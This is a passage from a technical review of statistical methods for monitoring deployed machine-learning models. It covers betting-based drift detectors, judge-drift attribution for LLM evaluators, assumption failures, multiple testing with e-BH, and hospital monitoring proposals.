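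For each new outcome, PITMonitor ranks its PIT among all PITs so far and converts the rank to a p-value. It bets on this p-value using a 100-bin histogram of earlier p-values, betting more on ranges where p-values have been common. It then updates the evidence with the weights 1/(j(j+1)) and raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. After an alarm, it estimates the start of the change as the time after which the p-values look least uniform.

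PITMonitor's null hypothesis requires only that the PITs are independent and keep the same distribution, so stable miscalibration does not violate it. The tests of Arnold and colleagues instead check whether forecasts are calibrated at all.

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven drift detectors from river, a Python library for data streams. The model was a neural network that predicted a number, and an outcome was available after every prediction. Each of 10,000 simulated streams had 2,500 steps before the drift and 2,500 after it. The drift was abrupt, was gradual, or started locally and expanded in stages. The table shows PITMonitor and the three river detectors with the fewest false alarms. Delays are in steps, averaged over the runs in which the method detected the drift.

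| Method | False alarms before drift | Detected: abrupt, gradual, expanding | Delay: abrupt, gradual, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 96.2%, 96.2% | 77, 189, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% | 27, 27, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 94.0%, 52.5% | 60, 168, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 90.0%, 22.0% | 405, 666, 2,050 |

The other four gave false alarms in at least 90% of streams. All the river detectors ran with their default settings, so tuning might have helped.

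PITMonitor detected the drift in every stream in which it had not already raised a false alarm, and so did ADWIN, which compares older and newer data within a window of changing length. ADWIN also had fewer false alarms and was much faster in all three scenarios, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms over an unlimited stream. Its false alarm rate of 0.9% is for the benchmark's 2,500 stable steps, and the rate could be much higher over several years. PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long the stream runs, but the benchmark is too short to show the benefit.

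The limit can slow detection. An account opened at step 2,501 has to multiply its stake by about 125 million before it can set off the alarm on its own. The abrupt drift was large enough for this to happen quickly, but the expanding drift was weak at first, and PITMonitor took most of the remaining stream to detect it. Its estimates of when the drift began were off by an average of 1.2 steps for abrupt drift, 6.8 for gradual drift and 1,839 for expanding drift, where it tended to pick the start of the last and strongest stage.

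The histogram also adapts slowly after long service, because thousands of uniform p-values from the stable period keep it almost flat. It needs many new p-values before it bets strongly, and the signal fades in the meantime. Farran suggests using fewer bins or occasionally resetting the histogram. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so the team has to compare the PITs before and after the change to see whether calibration got better or worse.

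### Learned bets on text and images

A team that monitors free text or images may not know what kind of change to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* lets the bet itself learn. In the approach of Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the monitor repeats these steps for each new case:

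1. It estimates from past cases when a change may have occurred.
2. It trains a small classifier to tell the cases before that time from those after it.
3. It applies this classifier to the new case and subtracts the average result on a calibration set, a fixed sample from before any change.
4. It multiplies the difference by 0.5, adds 1, and uses the result as the payout in the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion.

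For example, if the classifier gives the new case 0.7 and the calibration cases 0.5 on average, the payout is 1.1, and calculating it requires no true labels.

The calibration average only estimates the true average before the change, so the payouts are not exactly fair. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length meets its target in the limit of a large calibration set. In their simulations, 30 cases were enough. But the monitor reuses the calibration cases at every step, so an unrepresentative sample could bias many bets in the same direction.

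Researchers compared three ways of describing a case to a small classifier: numerical embeddings, features extracted from those embeddings, and yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. They also averaged the detectors based on embeddings and on questions. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience rose from 52% to 88%, the detector based on questions was fastest, and the language model found the right question, which was whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. When yellow bills or white crowns became more common in photographs of birds, the averaged detector was fastest. Monitors with a direction fixed in advance were generally slower, even when researchers had written that direction to describe the true change in the reviews.

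The last dataset came from a hospital system in San Francisco, where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The researchers used rheumatology notes from the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. The adaptive monitors detected the change much sooner than the fixed ones. Answers to the questions showed that doctors were less likely to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material after the update. The monitors had correctly detected a change, but many of the rheumatologists described it as largely an improvement, with better structured notes and more precise medication information.

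## What an alarm does and does not establish

An alarm at the 5% level means that the null hypothesis is false, that an event with a probability of at most 5% has occurred, or that the test's assumptions do not hold. An alarm can therefore occur when nothing has become worse. Even if the error rate has risen, the cause may lie outside the model.

When interest rates fall, for instance, many mortgage borrowers refinance and pay off their old loans early. More of them then prepay than a model predicted, even if the model still ranks them correctly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) monitors the number of prepayments and the ranking separately. One monitor compares the number of prepayments each month with the predicted number. The other takes the actual number as given and tests only which borrowers prepaid. If 300 of 20,000 borrowers prepay, for example, it checks whether they were mostly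 borrowers with high scores. A refinancing wave that raises everyone's odds by the same factor does not affect this test.

Xu applied both monitors to US home loans from January 2016 to August 2025. The count monitor crossed its threshold in January 2018, both for a model that Xu retrained every January and for one frozen in 2015. The which-loans test did not cross its threshold for either model. Xu suggests adjusting the overall level of the predictions after a count alarm, and reviewing the model only after a which-loans alarm. A single crossing of the count monitor is weak evidence, because the monitor restarts every month and its threshold is only 20. But it was above the threshold in about 70 of the 116 months.

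### Has the system changed, or its judge?

The tests described so far assume that the labels are correct. For products built on language models, the labels often come from a second language model, the judge, that scores each answer. The judge's provider may update it without notice, and a stricter judge makes an unchanged product look worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a second test that monitors the judge.

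Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some cases that people have scored, called anchors. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. With all scores between 0 and 1, Li rescales the gap to

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

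and compares it with b, the average of g over all anchors at the start. The betting factor 1 + λ(b − g) gathers evidence that the judge has become stricter, and 1 + λ(g − b) that it has become more lenient. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten tests, so for a total false-alarm probability of 10%, one of them must reach 100.

Meanwhile, a prediction-powered test checks the product for a fall in scores. The attribution rule combines the two alarms, using a waiting period of W cases called the guard window:

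- The verdict is "none" if neither test raises an alarm.
- It is "judge" if the anchor test raises an alarm, provided this comes no later than W cases after any alarm from the product test.
- It is "system" if the product test raises an alarm and the anchor test has not done so by the end of the guard window.

If the judge has not changed, the probability of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%, whatever happens to the product. There is no such limit on the opposite mistake, blaming the product for a change in the judge, which depends on which test is faster. (Li's conclusion states the guarantee the wrong way round.)

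Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 cases, with a change after the first 300 cases in each stream. A cheap model scored every case, and the judge, a stronger Gemini model, scored 30% of them. The judge also rescored one of 200 anchors at every fifth case.

In one experiment, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which lowered its average scores by up to 0.15 for answers and 0.23 for summaries. The table shows how many of 120 runs wrongly ended in the verdict "system". The rest ended in "judge".

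| Guard window W | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases | 29 | 5 |
| 150 cases | 18 | 1 |
| 300 cases | 10 | 0 |

The anchor test's median delay was 370 cases for answers and 205 for summaries, where the judge had changed more. (Li's abstract gives the perfect result for summaries as 240 out of 240, but the results table has only 120 such runs.)

In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. The product may therefore have become worse even when the verdict is "judge", so the team has to establish a new baseline with the changed judge and test the product again.

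In another experiment, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge and was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The verdict was "judge" in all 60 runs for answers, with a median delay of 498 cases, and in 50 of 60 for summaries, with a delay of 555. No run attributed the change to the system, but this was mostly because the product test can detect only falling scores.

With too few anchors, the method can return a "system" verdict when only the judge has changed. When Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, with W = 50, the usual 200 anchors led to this error in none of 60 runs for answers and 5 of 60 for summaries. With 50 anchors, and one rescored every 20 cases, the error occurred in 48 runs for answers and 58 for summaries. When only the product declined, the method with 200 anchors returned "system" in 41 runs for answers and 56 for summaries, returned "judge" in 2 runs for each, and missed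 the decline in the rest.

Li also ran two standard detectors on the same anchor scores. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every new score. The other was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold that Li calibrated on 60 streams without drift. Each cell gives the result for answers, then for summaries.

| Method | False alarms without drift | Lenient judge detected | Strict prompt detected |
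|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The detection rates seem to exclude alarms raised before the change, which would explain why the first rate is 97% rather than 100%. The z-test raises too many false alarms to be useful for continuous monitoring. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms, but for answers it detected the lenient judge no more often than it raised false alarms.

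These results may be somewhat better than a team would get in practice. Li reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores can vary from one call to the next, which makes b an estimate, and a small error in b could eventually cause a false alarm. The anchors also go out of date if people's standards change. The same idea could be used to check human judges. For example, a hospital could mix old scans with confirmed diagnoses into a radiologist's work.

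### When the test's assumptions fail

Conformal test martingales assume that the scores they monitor are exchangeable. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) examines a system where this assumption is doubtful. Pretrained models forecast a series 96 steps ahead, a small online learner corrected the forecasts, and a martingale monitored the errors of the corrected forecasts. An alarm made the learner adapt faster.

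The experiments used three pretrained models and five public data streams, covering electricity, weather and road traffic, with no artificial errors added. There were 135 runs in total, using three versions of the system and three random seeds. At a 5% level, at most about 7 runs should have raised an alarm. All 135 did, between 18 and 1,340 times each. On simulated exchangeable scores, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

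A follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), *The Premise Is the Problem*, identifies overlapping forecasts as one cause. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one unusual outcome affects 96 scores in a row. In a simulation without drift, the evidence crossed the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had its own outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee, provided the scoring rule stayed fixed.

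An alarm about overlapping scores is technically correct, because the scores are not exchangeable, and is false only as a warning of a harmful change. Some of the real streams may also have changed, since "clean" here means only that the researchers had not corrupted the data. Switching to e-detectors did not help, as they raised alarms in all 135 runs even with a threshold of 100,000.

Han and Qu recommend testing a monitor on data without drift before relying on it. The test has to include the whole system, because their monitor passed on simulated scores but raised alarms in all 60 runs when they ran drift-free data through the learner. The follow-up showed that the learner's estimate of the noise was still settling, which made its scores rise steadily.

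Such tests also help when a guarantee is unproven. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses one fixed reference set for every case and does not claim a proven limit on false alarms. It reports a false-alarm rate of at most 1% on its test streams, which is weak evidence about the rate on longer streams.

### What silence means

The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a model is good. In the running example, about half of models with a 15% error rate have not set off an alarm after 190 labels, or nearly five weeks at the hospital. Xu's which-loans test raised no alarm for the frozen model because it checks only whether the link between scores and prepayment has weakened beyond a set limit. Another of Xu's monitors, which looks for any change in that link, signalled a weakening in April 2018.

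To show that the error rate is low, the team has to reverse the bet, as in the section on bounded losses. The null hypothesis becomes "the error rate is at least 10%", and the team sets the design error q below that limit. With q at 5%, for example, a mistake halves the evidence and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. When the evidence reaches 20, the team certifies that the error rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 10% or more, the probability of ever issuing this certificate is at most 5%.

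With the design error q set to 5%, the certificate takes about 180 labels if the true error rate is 5%, and about 77 if it is 2%. If the true rate is 8%, the evidence for the certificate tends to shrink as labels arrive. Even with q set to 8%, the best choice for that rate, the certificate takes about 1,260 labels, or more than seven months at the hospital. A team that runs both tests should therefore expect many acceptable models to receive neither an alarm nor a certificate for a long time.

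As Timans and colleagues explain, the certificate remains valid only if cases keep coming independently from the same distribution. Suppose a model has an error rate of 2% for its first 200 cases and 15% afterwards. The test will probably certify the model before the decline begins, and it has no way to withdraw the certificate later. The labelled cases must also be representative or correctly reweighted.

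A team that cannot rule out drift can instead compute an upper bound on the running risk by applying Podkopaev and Ramdas's confidence sequence to 1 minus the loss. However, good early performance can then hide a recent decline.

### Many monitors at once

Suppose the hospital monitors 20 groups of patients, with a separate 5% test for each. If the model is acceptable for every group, the tests could raise one false alarm on average. If the groups are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. Monitoring several metrics or cut-offs also raises the chance of a false alarm.

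To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, the hospital can raise each threshold from 20 to 400. Since ln 400 is twice ln 20, a test then needs about 490 labels from its group instead of 245. Each group gets only two of the forty labels collected each week, so collecting 490 would take almost five years.

A single test of the overall error rate is faster, but it can miss a decline in one group. If the error rate rises from 10% to 30% in one of 20 equally large groups, the overall rate rises only to 11%. In Li's experiments, separate tests for each topic detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but tests that pooled all topics never did, whether the judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of cases.

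The e-BH procedure (the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure) is less strict than a threshold of 400 for every group. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The team ranks the K e-values from largest to smallest and compares the one at rank k with K/(kα). It then finds the last rank at which the e-value meets its threshold, and rejects the null hypotheses up to and including that rank. Here is an example with 20 groups and α = 5%, in which the 14 groups not shown all have e-values below 10:

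| Rank k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 400 | 200 | 133 | 100 | 80 | 67 |
| E-value | 310 | 180 | 140 | 120 | 95 | 10 |

The fifth e-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the hospital flags the first five groups, including the top two, whose e-values fall below their own thresholds. With a threshold of 400 for every group, it would have flagged none.

The guarantee holds however the e-values depend on one another, which matters because the same patient can belong to several groups. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) gives the exact limit as α times the share of null hypotheses that are true. In the first section's example of 1,000 models, 900 of them acceptable, nearly half of all alarms could be false, whereas e-BH would keep the average share of false alarms to at most 4.5%. But the e-value needed for an alarm rises from 20 to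 400 if the procedure flags 50 models, and higher if it flags fewer.

For continuous monitoring, every e-process must remain valid when the team uses data from all the groups to decide when to stop. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that this can fail if one group's data reveal what is about to happen in another. For example, two hospitals might have the same software fault, but one receives its labels a week earlier. The paper also proves that e-processes built in the usual way, from one e-value per step, stay valid if new outcomes depend on the past only through the current inputs.

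The guarantee applies to the list of flagged groups at the moment the team stops and acts on it. Groups can drop off the list when evidence weakens, so if the team keeps every group that has ever appeared on it, the share of false alarms may exceed 5%.

### After an alarm

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists automated retraining among the techniques teams use. False alarms can do much more harm when they trigger an automatic response. In Han and Qu's experiment, repeated alarms on the weather stream kept the learner in its fast-adapting state. When a burst of large errors came, the peak error with one pretrained model was 12 times as high as without the monitor. With the other two models, the forecasts diverged in all six runs. The main cause was a part of the response that made the learner treat its existing estimates as uncertain.

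The divergence required immediate access to all 96 outcomes, which no real forecaster has. When outcomes arrived 96 steps late, no run diverged, but the average error was about 1.4 to 2.4 times as high as without the monitor.

Adaptation can also prevent the monitor from detecting a problem. Han and colleagues found that the learner adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors no longer revealed the change. The uncorrected model's errors stayed high, so a team should keep monitoring that model as well.

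After retraining, the team needs a new test because the old evidence is about the old model. The new model's evidence starts at 1 and grows or shrinks with labels the team did not use for training. Old labelled cases can help only if the team kept them out of training and they still resemble current cases.

Each new test also brings another 5% chance of a false alarm. A team that retrains every three months for five years runs 20 tests and could average one false alarm. To keep the lifetime probability at 5%, it has to divide α among all future tests. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a scheme for a classifier of social media data, where each rejection leads to a new classifier. The first test runs at α/10.58. The divisor is the sum of 1/s^1.1 over all positive whole numbers s, so the levels of successive tests could shrink slowly, in proportion to 1/s^1.1, without their total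 exceeding α. With α = 5%, the first threshold is about 212, and the running example needs about 440 labels instead of 245.

The team can also compare the new model with the old one before switching. *On the Tightness and Computational Tractability of Higher-Dimensional Confidence Sequences* (2026) does this for two classifiers of census data, using six metrics at once to certify a gain in overall accuracy while checking for losses in four subgroups.

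#### Confirming a correction

The team can sometimes correct the model's probabilities for label shift without retraining the model, then check the correction against new labels with Choi's likelihood-ratio test, introduced earlier. If the team estimates the correction from a pilot batch, it must leave that batch out of the test.

Choi simulated a regression model trained on 50 cases. When the model's original predictions were calibrated, the test wrongly confirmed a correction within 200 labels in 3.25% of runs. That rate rose to 36.45% when the true variance was twice the model's predicted variance, and to 90.65% when it was four times as large. The proposed correction also widened the model's predictions, so it could improve an overconfident model even without label shift. A team should therefore check calibration before using this test. Proposing a shift of the wrong size reduced power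 but did not invalidate the false-alarm guarantee.

A correction based on reliable prior knowledge can be better than one estimated from a few labels. In Choi's simulation with ten labels, the average prediction loss was 1.79 without a correction, 1.65 with an estimated one and 1.59 with the true one. The true correction is a best case, since a real team would not know the exact shift.

### Should hospitals be required to test?

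Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review covered gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may monitor their tools without publishing a plan. They argue that hospitals should monitor predictive models with hypothesis tests that have explicit error rates. Under their proposal, a hospital would first test whether the data have changed and, if so, whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. It would then look for the affected patient groups, label more of their cases and recalibrate the model.

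Three alternatives each have drawbacks. A model that learns continuously can adapt without waiting for a test, but it needs frequent labels and has no fixed version for a regulator to audit. It may also fit noise and become less accurate without anyone noticing. Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability that something has changed, but it depends on well-chosen priors, which hospitals rarely have, and does not show which patients are affected. Conformal martingales need few assumptions about the form of the data, but they require exchangeability, and hospital data are often correlated over time and within sites.

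The objection about correlated data also applies to the paper's own proposal, which assumes independent cases within each period. Its two-stage order is also a weakness, because the second test never checks for a decline that the first one misses.

Most of the tests the paper lists, such as the t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, are designed for a single look at the data. It mentions sequential looks and e-BH only briefly. A hospital that checks every Monday would need corrected thresholds or an anytime-valid test to keep the explicit error rates the paper calls for.
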